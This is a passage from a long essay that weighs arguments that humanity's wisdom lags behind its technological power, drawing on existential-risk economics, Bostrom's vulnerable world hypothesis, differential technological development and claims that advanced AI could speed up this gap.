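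Writers on the gap usually ask for wisdom to catch up with power, but in this model catching up only stops the danger from growing. This point does not depend on the model's formula. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that humanity can survive indefinitely only if its total hazard over all future time is finite, which roughly means that the world has to keep getting safer.

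The model is not evidence for premise 3, because dividing by wisdom assumes it. Real hazards also may not change smoothly. They might jump when someone invents a particular weapon, or stop depending on wisdom once some basic safeguards are in place.

### Whether the danger will pass

The bottom row of the table describes a time of perils, a period of unusually high existential risk followed by lasting safety if humanity survives. The phrase is Sagan's, and he and Ord both hope that we are living in such a period. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that Sagan and Ord have not given good reasons to expect the danger to end, and that without this expectation, reducing the risk is worth much less than they think.

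Thorstad starts from a simple model, which he credits to Ord, in which every century of human history has the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives the present century, it can expect to last 1/r centuries, counting this one. That is five centuries if the risk is 20 per cent and fifty if it is 2 per cent.

A project might halve the risk in the present century only. If the risk was 20 per cent in every century, the project adds 10 percentage points to the chance of surviving this one, and 10 per cent of an expected future of five centuries is half a century. If the risk was 2 per cent, it adds one percentage point, and 1 per cent of fifty centuries is also half a century. The project is worth the same in both cases, because a higher risk in every century makes the present more dangerous but the future shorter.

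Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, the person should do a great deal to get through it. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have left.

Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one strengthens the case for reducing risk only a little. Suppose the value of each century rises steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first. A project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is then worth as much as 50 centuries like this one if the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, but only half of one if the risk is 20 per cent.

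Lasting safety makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts for twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. If the danger ends after two centuries but the later risk is 1 per cent a century, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries. So the cut is worth many centuries only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad (2023) adds in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people who calculate the value of preventing extinction often ignore background risk, the chance that something else will destroy humanity anyway.

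This is a serious problem for the wisdom gap argument because its supporters think technology has made risk high, and future technology will probably be more powerful. To expect lasting safety, they need a reason to think wisdom will overtake power and stay ahead of it.

Thorstad considers whether growing wisdom could sharply reduce the risk and finds the idea "thin on details". He says neither Sagan nor Ord explains what becoming wise would involve, why anyone should expect a dramatic increase in wisdom, or how it would reduce the risk so much so soon. He accepts that people may become less prejudiced and more used to thinking about the future, but he considers these moderate, familiar trends that could not make humanity hundreds of times safer.

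Thorstad then considers two of Ord's civilizational virtues, unity and patience. A united humanity would care more about existential risk than a single country does, because its government would count everyone's lives. But a country with 5 per cent of the world's people would be counting only twenty times as many lives as before, and Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by much more than a factor of twenty. A patient civilization would give more weight to future generations, but he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

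Thorstad's argument about unity is less convincing than it looks. In the earlier model of an arms race, rulers who counted both peoples' lives were considering only twice as many people, yet they had no reason to race as long as they trusted each other. Unity can remove a source of risk as well as lead governments to put more effort into reducing risk. Voters have also accepted central banks meant to be more patient than politicians. But these examples show only that wisdom could bring lasting safety, and Thorstad asks why anyone should expect it to.

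*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that nobody should be confident either way about whether humanity will survive for a very long time. On Thorstad's own figures, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 per cent a century. Someone who gives this future only a 10 per cent chance should still value the cut at 16 centuries. This reply is good if 10 per cent is a reasonable estimate, but Thorstad has seen little reason to believe in that future at all.

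Thorstad's objection does not count against premise 3, because a lack of wisdom can be dangerous now even if no safe period lies ahead. It also matters less to anyone who cares mainly about people alive today. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion of them, cutting that chance by a tenth, to 18 per cent, saves 160 million lives on average. Thorstad accepts that some projects may be worth paying for on those grounds alone.

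### Inventions that a wise public could not handle

Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that even if the average person became much wiser, that might not be enough to prevent catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and that people cannot uninvent a technology.

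His main example is a world in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. People would need only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, instead of plutonium or enriched uranium. A government could try to ban nuclear physics, but students would work out the secret, and glass is everywhere. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction and that no punishment would deter them. One in a million is about 8,000 people today.

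Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Such an event need not be an existential catastrophe.

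Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from weapons that are easy to make by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether it would take one such person, ten, a hundred or ten thousand to devastate civilization with a new weapon, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving their number covers only about a third of one power of ten, so it makes a difference only if the number needed falls in that range.

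Better motives would help more when only a few governments have the weapon. If submarines became easy to track, for example, two nuclear powers might each doubt that they could strike back after an attack, and might attack first out of fear. Bostrom notes that this would be much less alarming if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

Greater altruism would help less with a danger that billions of people cause together. An action might add a little to everyone's income but devastate civilization if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that a gain of less than 1 per cent of income could be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became more altruistic and resisted anything below 2 per cent, they would prevent the disaster only when the gain lay between 1 and 2 per cent.

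He also considers a purely accidental disaster. Before the Bikini test of March 1954, physicists calculated that the bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. Physicists had earlier calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right. Even a wise and united humanity could make such a mistake, so catastrophe could happen without a lag in wisdom.

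Bostrom concludes that general protection against black balls would require policing good enough to stop almost every dangerous individual and global governance strong enough to restrain states. He acknowledges that the necessary surveillance could help a tyranny. He also doubts that governments could wait for a clear warning, because setting up these systems would take years and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. The United States and the Soviet Union knew for decades that they could destroy each other but disarmed only in part.

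The vulnerable world hypothesis supports premise 3 if wisdom includes the ability to act together, since lacking the institutions Bostrom calls for would then count as lacking wisdom. It gives much less support to the idea that making people better educated or kinder would keep them safe. It also suggests that danger may rise in jumps, because a foolish society could go unharmed for centuries if none of its inventions was a black ball. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

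### One mistake among a hundred

A group can do something disastrous even if everyone in it means well. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who all want only what is best for everyone and can each take some step. Each person's judgement of the step is slightly wrong, sometimes too hopeful and sometimes too gloomy. If the step is harmful, it happens as soon as one of them is hopeful enough to take it. They call this the unilateralist's curse. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

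The arithmetic is the same as for the million people who could each build a weapon. If each actor independently has a 1 per cent chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is about 10 per cent for ten actors and 63 per cent for a hundred. The members of the larger group are no more foolish, but each would have to be a tenth as likely to make the mistake to bring the group's risk back down to about 10 per cent.

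Changing the rules can achieve far more than this. If at least five of the hundred had to agree before anyone could act, the chance of a fatal mistake would fall from 63 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, even if none of them became wiser. This works only if their mistakes are independent, since people who all shared a false belief would satisfy any such rule. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to be more reluctant to act alone.

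Requiring agreement also lets people block something good, as permanent members of the UN Security Council can with their vetoes. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent has usually been beneficial, and quotes an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support their principle. The argument is strong for ordinary initiatives, because people can learn from the ones that fail, but much weaker when a single failure would kill everyone. Arkhipov's lone refusal on B-59 mattered because the rule required his consent.

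### Whether growth makes people safer

In the simple model, more power always means more danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that power can also make people safer, partly by getting them through dangerous periods faster. Suppose weapons run ahead of defences for a time, and the risk of catastrophe during this period is 1 per cent a year. If the period lasts 50 years, the total risk is 39 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast and the period lasts 25 years, the total risk is 22 per cent.

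But if the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so hurrying does not make it more likely. Stopping would be the worst choice, because the present level of danger would continue for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

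The other reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. In their economic model, a society with technology A chooses to consume a fraction x of what the technology allows, or A × x. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β is larger than both α and 1. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology improves tenfold and the society keeps x the same, the hazard also rises tenfold. If it instead cuts x to a fifth, it still consumes twice as much as before, but the hazard falls by 60 per cent, since 10 × 0.2² is 0.4.

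As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, a rational planner will eventually cut existential risk so quickly that humanity has a real chance of surviving indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. It gives an economic reason, which Thorstad said was missing, to believe in a time of perils. The result does not depend on how much the planner cares about the distant future.

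Aschenbrenner's first version of the model, from 2020, already included conditions under which nobody could prevent an eventual catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) are more optimistic in a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, concluding that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. Other economists are more cautious. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a study of economic growth and existential risk from AI, Growiec (2025) finds a need for stronger safeguards.

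Growth helps in this way only if safety speeds up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while protective policies improve at their old pace, and catastrophe becomes certain. The simple model at the start of this section gives the same result. If power doubles every 10 years instead of every 20, and wisdom every 5 instead of every 10, the chance of surviving indefinitely rises from 97 to almost 99 per cent. If only power speeds up, both double every 10 years and the chance falls to zero.

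Faster growth also doesn't help when the danger comes from making a discovery rather than from living with it. A commenter in the online discussion *existential risk and economic growth* asked whether faster growth just means drawing balls from Bostrom's urn sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that it can mean this. If people run ten experiments that each have a 5 per cent chance of ending civilization, the total risk is about 40 per cent whether they take twenty years or two hundred. Stopping before the dangerous experiments would be safer.

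The largest doubt is about the assumption of a single planner. In a discussion of the first version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the model treats the world as if it made a single decision. In reality, each country would suffer only part of the harm from a global catastrophe and would like the others to pay for preventing it. Thorstad makes the same criticism, and adds that safety work can itself be dangerous, as Sagan saw with deflecting asteroids. The later versions address Thorstad's complaint that the first treated consumption, rather than technology, as the source of danger. But their hopeful results about wealth still depend on good policy, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy could make faster growth more dangerous.

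The growth model assumes a planner who weighs every risk on behalf of all humanity, and such a planner already has much of what Ord means by civilizational wisdom. The model is therefore a better argument against premise 2 than against premise 3. It suggests that people want more safety as they grow richer, which is one way of becoming wiser, but it doesn't show whether rival governments will provide that safety. Growing wealth has not yet led governments to cut global carbon emissions.

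### Deutsch and the risk of standing still

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that knowledge is dangerous unless wisdom keeps it in check. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people will always face problems because their knowledge is always incomplete, but that they can solve any problem the laws of physics allow if they create the right knowledge. He thinks all evils come from a lack of knowledge, including moral and political knowledge, which people improve as they do science, by guessing at better ideas and criticizing them. On this view, wisdom is a kind of knowledge, and a society that creates knowledge quickly should be gaining wisdom too.

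Deutsch also argues that there is no safe level of technology at which to stop. He points out that a winter night in Oxford could kill a person who had no clothing or other technology. A society that stopped inventing would keep its existing dangers and could not learn to deal with new ones. In the simple model, too, if power and wisdom both stop growing today, the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent a year and catastrophe is eventually certain, as it is when wisdom only keeps pace with power.

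But a problem that people can solve in principle may still kill them before they solve it. With Bostrom's easy bomb, for example, a defence might take decades to invent, while one person could use the bomb within a day. Deutsch could answer that people don't always have to suffer a disaster to learn from a mistake, because they can discover it by criticizing an idea before they act on it. Physicists did this when they checked whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But they had to ask the right question in time, and Deutsch's argument doesn't guarantee that people will.

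Deutsch's case is strongest against stopping all progress. In the simple model, if power alone stopped growing while wisdom kept doubling every 40 years, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 94 per cent. Deutsch would doubt that anyone could arrange this, because people cannot predict what they will discover or which discoveries they will need.

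## Advancing wisdom before power: differential intellectual progress

Deutsch's argument implies that people probably can't stop power from growing while wisdom continues to grow. Most supporters of premise 5, that people should advance wisdom ahead of power, have a more modest aim. They expect both to keep growing and hope to change which advances come first.

### From safer technologies to safer ideas

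Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed this as an alternative to slowing all technology. He considered a permanent halt in technology an existential catastrophe too, because humanity would never reach its potential. He also thought that bans on profitable technologies would sometimes be broken. An imperfect ban may be good enough for CFCs, because a little illegal production does little damage, but not for a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild, because a single breach could be fatal to humanity.

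People can affect how fast each technology arrives and perhaps the order. Bostrom therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. In biology, it means putting vaccines, protective gear and disease sensors ahead of weapons. He considered an advance neutral if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless responsible countries make it first.

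Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, widened the idea because they thought better technology would not be enough to make AI safe. People would also have to work out what goals an AI system should have and how it should make decisions, which are partly philosophical problems. They recommended differential intellectual progress, which means putting risk-reducing intellectual progress ahead of risk-increasing intellectual progress. For AI, this meant that work on safety should outpace work on capability. According to LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI risk, a dangerous system requires only general AI, while a safe one also requires a theory of how to make it safe. Faster chips could help with either, but on their own they bring the dangerous system closer.

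Brian Tomasik, a writer mainly concerned with reducing suffering, applied the idea to society as a whole in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He argued that nearly everyone gains if philosophy, social science and institutions for cooperation advance before faster computing. In a race to build AI, each team has to build whatever will win, even if the team would much prefer something else. If the race slows down, the teams have time to bargain over a result they all prefer.

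Tomasik accepts that richer societies tend to be more reflective, but asks whether a society is wiser at a given level of technology if it gets there slowly. He thinks that if medieval people had developed technology so fast that they were about to build general AI, their institutions would also have improved quickly, but they would have made worse decisions than people who had several more centuries to learn. He also warns that reflection has to spread widely, because if only the careful people slow down, the others are more likely to develop the technology first.

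Michael Aird, writing for Convergence Analysis, a research group, sorted out the terms by how much each covers.

| Term | What it covers | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Differential technological development | Tools and techniques | Better disease sensors |
| Differential intellectual progress | Tools, techniques and all other knowledge | A theory of what goals to give AI |
| Differential progress | All lasting changes, including those that need no new ideas | The spread of democracy to countries that already know about it |

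"Progress" here need not mean improvement, so a rise in nationalism could count as risk-increasing progress. According to *Differential progress*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, Bostrom later used "technology" so broadly that it included institutions and ideologies. That makes his original term, "differential technological development", almost as broad as "differential progress".

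Aird also distinguishes differential progress from doing good in general. Giving people mosquito nets saves lives but may not affect the risk of catastrophe. Slowing a very useful technology that carries a tiny risk would count as differential progress but could still be wrong. Premise 5 is closest to differential progress, the broadest of the terms, because wisdom includes the ability to act together. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan, for example, failed for lack of trust rather than lack of ideas.

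### Why the order of arrival might matter

The argument for giving some advances priority has three steps.

1. Much technology will arrive sooner or later, as long as research continues.
2. People can change the order in which it arrives.
3. The order affects the risk of catastrophe.

Bostrom's strong version of step 1, the technological completion conjecture, holds that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, unless research stops (EA Forum, *Technological completion conjecture*). In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg defends a looser version that covers only important capabilities. He points out that in 1923 Haldane foresaw the genetic enhancement of human health, and that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui has since edited human embryos without state oversight.

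Sandberg also reviewed attempts to ban or restrict technologies. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely to please the dairy industry. In the 1990s, the American government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, but computer code was too easy to copy. Bans on human cloning have held, mainly because hardly anyone wants to clone people. He concluded that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can decide, but that no ban had been completely effective.

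This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a list of technologies that people imagined and later built leaves out the ones that nobody ever built. But the argument requires only a good chance that dangerous technologies will arrive, and a ban that fails after thirty years may still have given people thirty years to prepare.

For step 2, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the atomic bomb and the Moon landing forward by at least a decade each. Sandberg calls them bad examples, because a superpower in an arms race paid for both. He prefers the example of solar power, which governments and companies supported for decades while it was too expensive to compete. The price of solar panels fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 per cent. Early buyers therefore made solar power cheaper for later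 ones.

European sea voyages illustrate step 3. Sandberg sees no strong reason why Europeans had to begin long voyages before anyone invented vaccines. If vaccines had come first, the people of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that sailors brought. Cryptographers are trying to get the order right with quantum computers by developing and installing new codes before anyone builds a machine powerful enough to break nearly all of today's encryption.

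Suppose a new weapon arrives in 20 years and the defence against it in 30, with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk is 18 per cent. Bringing the defence forward by five years cuts it to 10 per cent, and so does delaying the weapon by five years. If both arrive five years early, the risk is still 18 per cent, and people face it sooner.

Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, has made a similar point against the common view that general progress is the best thing to work for. He thinks economic growth does enormous good and should probably be the priority for anyone who cares only about the next few generations. But growth has physical limits. An economy that grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would become about 10^86 times larger, far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Christiano concludes that people in the distant future will be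 about equally well off whether or not their ancestors sped up progress. If the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, people would have had a better century, and everything after that would have happened a hundred years early, including the invention of dangerous weapons. He thinks changing the balance between the problems people create and the problems they solve is about ten times as important as speeding up everything.

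One reply to Christiano is that asteroids can strike whether or not humanity is ready, so faster progress shortens the time people spend unprotected. He put the combined risk from such outside threats below 0.01 per cent a year, and a critic answered that this could still add up to 10 per cent over a thousand years. The survival record of *Homo sapiens* favours Christiano here, because the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated from it, 1 in 87,000 a year, gives only about 1 per cent over a thousand years. The critic's stronger reply was that people know how to speed progress up, but it is much less clear that they know how to steer it.

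### Questions that can wait

Advancing wisdom ahead of power doesn't require people to settle every deep question first. Bostrom restated his principle in *Superintelligence* (2014) and asked in the last chapter which philosophical work is urgent. He argues that the value of a discovery is the value of having it sooner than people otherwise would. Even people with moderately enhanced intelligence would be better at philosophy than today's philosophers, so there may be little point in solving a problem now that they could solve more easily. He calls the urgent work "philosophy with a deadline". People can wait to find out whether numbers exist, but they need to know what goals to give a powerful AI system before they switch it on.

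Ord proposes a much longer postponement in *The Precipice*. He thinks humanity's first task is to reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Then would come the long reflection, a period in which people could take as long as they needed to work out what kind of future would be best. Other work could continue during this period, but people should be confident of the broad aim before taking any step that could irreversibly determine the future, which might include settling other star systems.

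The long reflection removes part of the difficulty of defining wisdom, since for now people need to agree only on surviving and keeping the alternatives open. But the economist Robin Hanson has objected that someone would have to stop every group that wanted to act before the reflection was over. An authority strong enough to do that for centuries could become the permanent tyranny that Ord fears. The long reflection also begins only after the risk is low, so it doesn't help anyone reduce the risk.

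### Four advances and their users

Whether an advance adds to wisdom or to power depends largely on who uses it and for what. The table below shows how this applies to four advances.

| Advance | Use that lowers risk | Use that raises risk | Likely direction of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of AI goals | Developers build systems that do what people intend | Developers release more powerful systems sooner, or a dictator gets an obedient one | Down, if the theory comes before the systems that need it |
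| Treaty verification | Inspectors show rivals that nobody is cheating | Military planners locate the weapons they would want to destroy first | Down |
| Cheaper gene synthesis | Laboratories develop vaccines faster | A small group makes a pathogen | Up, until sellers can screen orders reliably |
| Better forecasting | Governments see dangers earlier | Armed forces use it to get ahead of rivals | Uncertain, perhaps slightly down |

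Treaty verification is the clearest case, because it gives the two wise rulers in the arms race model grounds to trust each other. A device that confirms the number of warheads without revealing where they are makes both sides safer, but one that tracks submarines could tempt either side to strike first. Verification also doesn't help if governments refuse to let inspectors in.

Gene synthesis shows that the same advance can be dangerous at one time and fairly safe at another. Sandberg argues that DNA companies need better ways to check orders, because comparing them with lists of known dangerous sequences won't catch every attempted misuse. If sellers had reliable screening and manufacturers built it into benchtop machines, cheaper synthesis would mostly be good news. A funder who can't stop the price from falling can still pay for better screening.

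Forecasting is harder to classify because it helps people pursue whatever goals they already have. Tomasik notes that better methods for making decisions would indirectly speed up technology, and wonders whether armies would use them to accelerate arms races. A reliable forecast that a rival will have a new weapon in three years might persuade a government to negotiate, or to attack before then.

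### When nobody can tell what an advance will do

Premise 5 requires people to judge the effects of inventions in advance, and their record is poor. When someone asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether it would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers used his book in designing the stealth bomber.

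Bostrom's own judgements changed as well. In 2002 he thought superintelligence should come early because it would help with other risks, and he recommended pursuing information technology and surveillance as vigorously as possible. By 2014 he had listed several reasons why faster computers could make AI harder to control, including that they would leave less time to prepare and allow more groups to join the race. Surveillance also has risks, since Ord's route to a permanent tyranny depends on it. If the principle's inventor could be so unsure about computers, governments will probably often be unsure too.

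People in progress studies, a movement that wants to speed up scientific and economic progress, tend to press this objection hardest. According to Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, they are likely to think that nobody can foresee the distant future or influence it in a controlled way, and to refuse to give probabilities when too much is unknown. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, which takes this side, noted that it also argues that dangerous technologies such as AI can protect people from other dangers, and that those who do the steering have motives besides making the world better.

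Sandberg replies that some effects are easy to predict. Physicists could tell that nuclear bombs would be more destructive than ordinary ones long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Making a virus more contagious is also plainly risky, since the danger is part of what the researchers set out to create. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. It is hardest for general tools like the internet, whose value people still dispute. This answer limits the principle to cases where people can judge the effects.

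The fullest academic treatment of the idea has become more modest in the same way. In the 2022 working paper *Differential technology development*, Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and three colleagues called it a "responsible innovation principle". By December 2023, Sandbrink and colleagues had changed "principle" to "consideration" in the title. They now describe it as one way to generate options, which governments should then judge more broadly. Governments would need to foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and the researchers find that each is sometimes possible.

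Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has taken up the idea with more enthusiasm. Since 2023 he has argued for "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack without giving a central authority control of them.

Sandberg sees an advantage in people judging inventions differently. A useful safety project needs only one backer, just as a harmful project does under the unilateralist's curse. If each of ten funders independently has only a 30 per cent chance of recognizing the safety project's value, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will.

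### Safety work that speeds up the danger

Research meant to make a technology safer can also make it more powerful or more popular. In 2017 Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which of two results is better. They saw it partly as a step towards systems that do what people want. OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's success after its release in November 2022 drew far more money and talent into the race to build more capable AI.

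Christiano has defended the work, arguing that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with faster and more abrupt change when they discovered their mistake. Bostrom is suspicious of arguments like this, which he calls second-guessing. Tomasik explains that someone can use them to justify either policy whatever the facts are, by saying that slowing a technology gives people time to think or that speeding it up makes people take the risks seriously while they are still small.

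Some defences depend on the danger already existing in a mild form, since researchers can't test a treatment for a disease nobody has seen. Whether safety research is worthwhile therefore depends on how much danger it removes and how much it shortens the time left to prepare. Suppose that a method cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points but brings advanced AI forward by three years, and that other safety work would have cut the risk by half a point in each of those years. The method still reduces the risk by half a point overall. If it brings AI forward by five years, it increases the risk by half a point. Nobody has good figures for either quantity, but the calculation shows how safety research could increase the overall risk.

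### Wiser methods in the service of bad ends

Tomasik acknowledges exceptions to his claim that nearly everyone gains from wisdom. He imagines two Stone Age tribes, one that wants to leave the land untouched and one that wants to develop it. While both are ignorant, the land stays as it is. If both become wiser, the second tribe may learn how to develop the land, and the first would lose what it cared about. But he adds that wiser tribes are also more likely to agree on modest development with some land protected, which could leave both better off than a war would.

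His other example is less reassuring. Tomasik fears that settling space would spread suffering, so he probably opposes shelters meant to help civilization survive a disaster. Suppose that ten people work for shelters and one works against them, and that better education multiplies both numbers by a hundred. The supporters' lead then grows from 9 to 900. People with unusual values may therefore lose when everyone becomes more capable.

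The same problem arises with rulers who have bad aims. Better planning and coordination would have helped the Soviet officials who ran Biopreparat as much as the officials trying to stop them. This is a reason to prefer advances that do little for people with bad intentions. A sensor that detects an unfamiliar virus in sewage is of little use to someone who wants to start an epidemic, while better general decision-making would help that person too. It also suggests that only part of what people call wisdom is safe to advance everywhere.

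### What waiting costs

Slowing a technology can cause deaths that no later benefit will undo. Christiano finds his own conclusion painful for this reason, and compares slowing growth for the sake of the distant future to hurting the people around him. Speeding up protection instead of slowing dangerous technology avoids much of this harm. Aird tentatively prefers this approach because people usually resist attempts to restrict knowledge or funding, and extra research often brings other benefits. But money and scientists are limited, and protection may still not arrive in time.

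About 60 million people die each year. If an advance in biology would prevent one death in a hundred, delaying it by a year would lead to 600,000 more deaths. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points to save lives on balance.

Whether it could do so depends on disputed estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens. The year's delay would have to remove about 1/440 of the risk if Ord's figure of 3.3 per cent is right, and three-quarters of it if the superforecasters' figure of 0.01 per cent is right. Both calculations assume that people would use the extra year to make themselves safer. They also leave out pandemics that would kill millions without ending humanity, and counting these would strengthen the case for delay.

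## Why advanced AI is said to widen the gap

The best-known argument for premise 4, that advanced AI widens the gap, is that AI could speed up discovery without giving governments more time to respond. If AI takes over much of the work of research, a single year could bring as many new medicines, weapons and political shocks as ten years do now. People also argue that AI improves technical skill faster than judgement, gives dangerous skills to more people, and makes people's own judgement worse. The evidence for these four mechanisms differs a great deal, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

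### A century of change in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, and the bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima about three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response, and Arkhipov less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course.

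If people had also thought and talked ten times as fast, the same events would just have come sooner. But better machines don't make people think faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore compare the accelerated decade to an ordinary century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be why its meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine was almost a month after the trial results came out.

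They expect such a decade because of a difference in growth rates. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computing power that developers use to train leading AI systems has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result about threefold a year, so effective computing power grows more than tenfold a year. If AI does 1 per cent as much research as people do, and its contribution grows tenfold every year, total research rises by only about a tenth in the first year. After two years it has doubled, and after four it is about a hundred times what people could do alone.

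The weakest step in the argument is from more thinking to faster technological progress. More thinking won't make cells grow faster in a dish, for example. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and expect slower gains in particle physics and drug development than in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They claim that people would make worse decisions during fast progress, but not that fast progress would be worse overall than slow progress.

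The simple model of the gap shows why faster technological progress could matter. In its most hopeful case, power doubles every 20 years and wisdom every 10, and humanity has a 97 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Suppose instead that power doubles five times in the first decade, which would normally take a century, while wisdom still doubles once. At the end of the decade the hazard is 1.6 per cent a year, compared with 0.003 per cent if the same growth in power had taken a century. Even if power then goes back to doubling every 20 years, the chance of surviving indefinitely falls to about 60 per cent. This assumes that wisdom grows at a fixed rate and gains nothing from the extra research, which Deutsch would dispute.

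Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes much the same argument. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and doubts that its social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield it". As an analogy for advanced AI, he imagines that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel prizewinner, appear in one country in about 2027 and can act ten times as fast as anyone else. A national security adviser would have to ask what these people wanted, whether terrorists could hire them and whether a dictator could use them to seize power, and would also worry about the economy and how well the world could withstand so much change. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another of his essays, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-like creature in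 *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

Amodei's evidence for how fast AI is advancing comes largely from his own company. He wrote in a January essay that AI already produced much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next system, and that within one or two years AI might build its successor without people. Outsiders can't easily check this, and Quartz read the essay as partly a positioning statement. Amodei also warned that AI might advance much more slowly than he imagined.

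### Answers that a machine can check

Speed would be less worrying if AI sped up moral and political thinking as much as engineering. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about this problem on LessWrong for many years, thinks it probably won't. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good answers, so they need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, and a computer can check a mathematical proof. Philosophers have no such test and are still arguing about questions that Plato raised. Strategy can be tested, but the results come too late to train on. A government learns only decades later whether its nuclear policy was sound, and it can't repeat those decades to test a different one.

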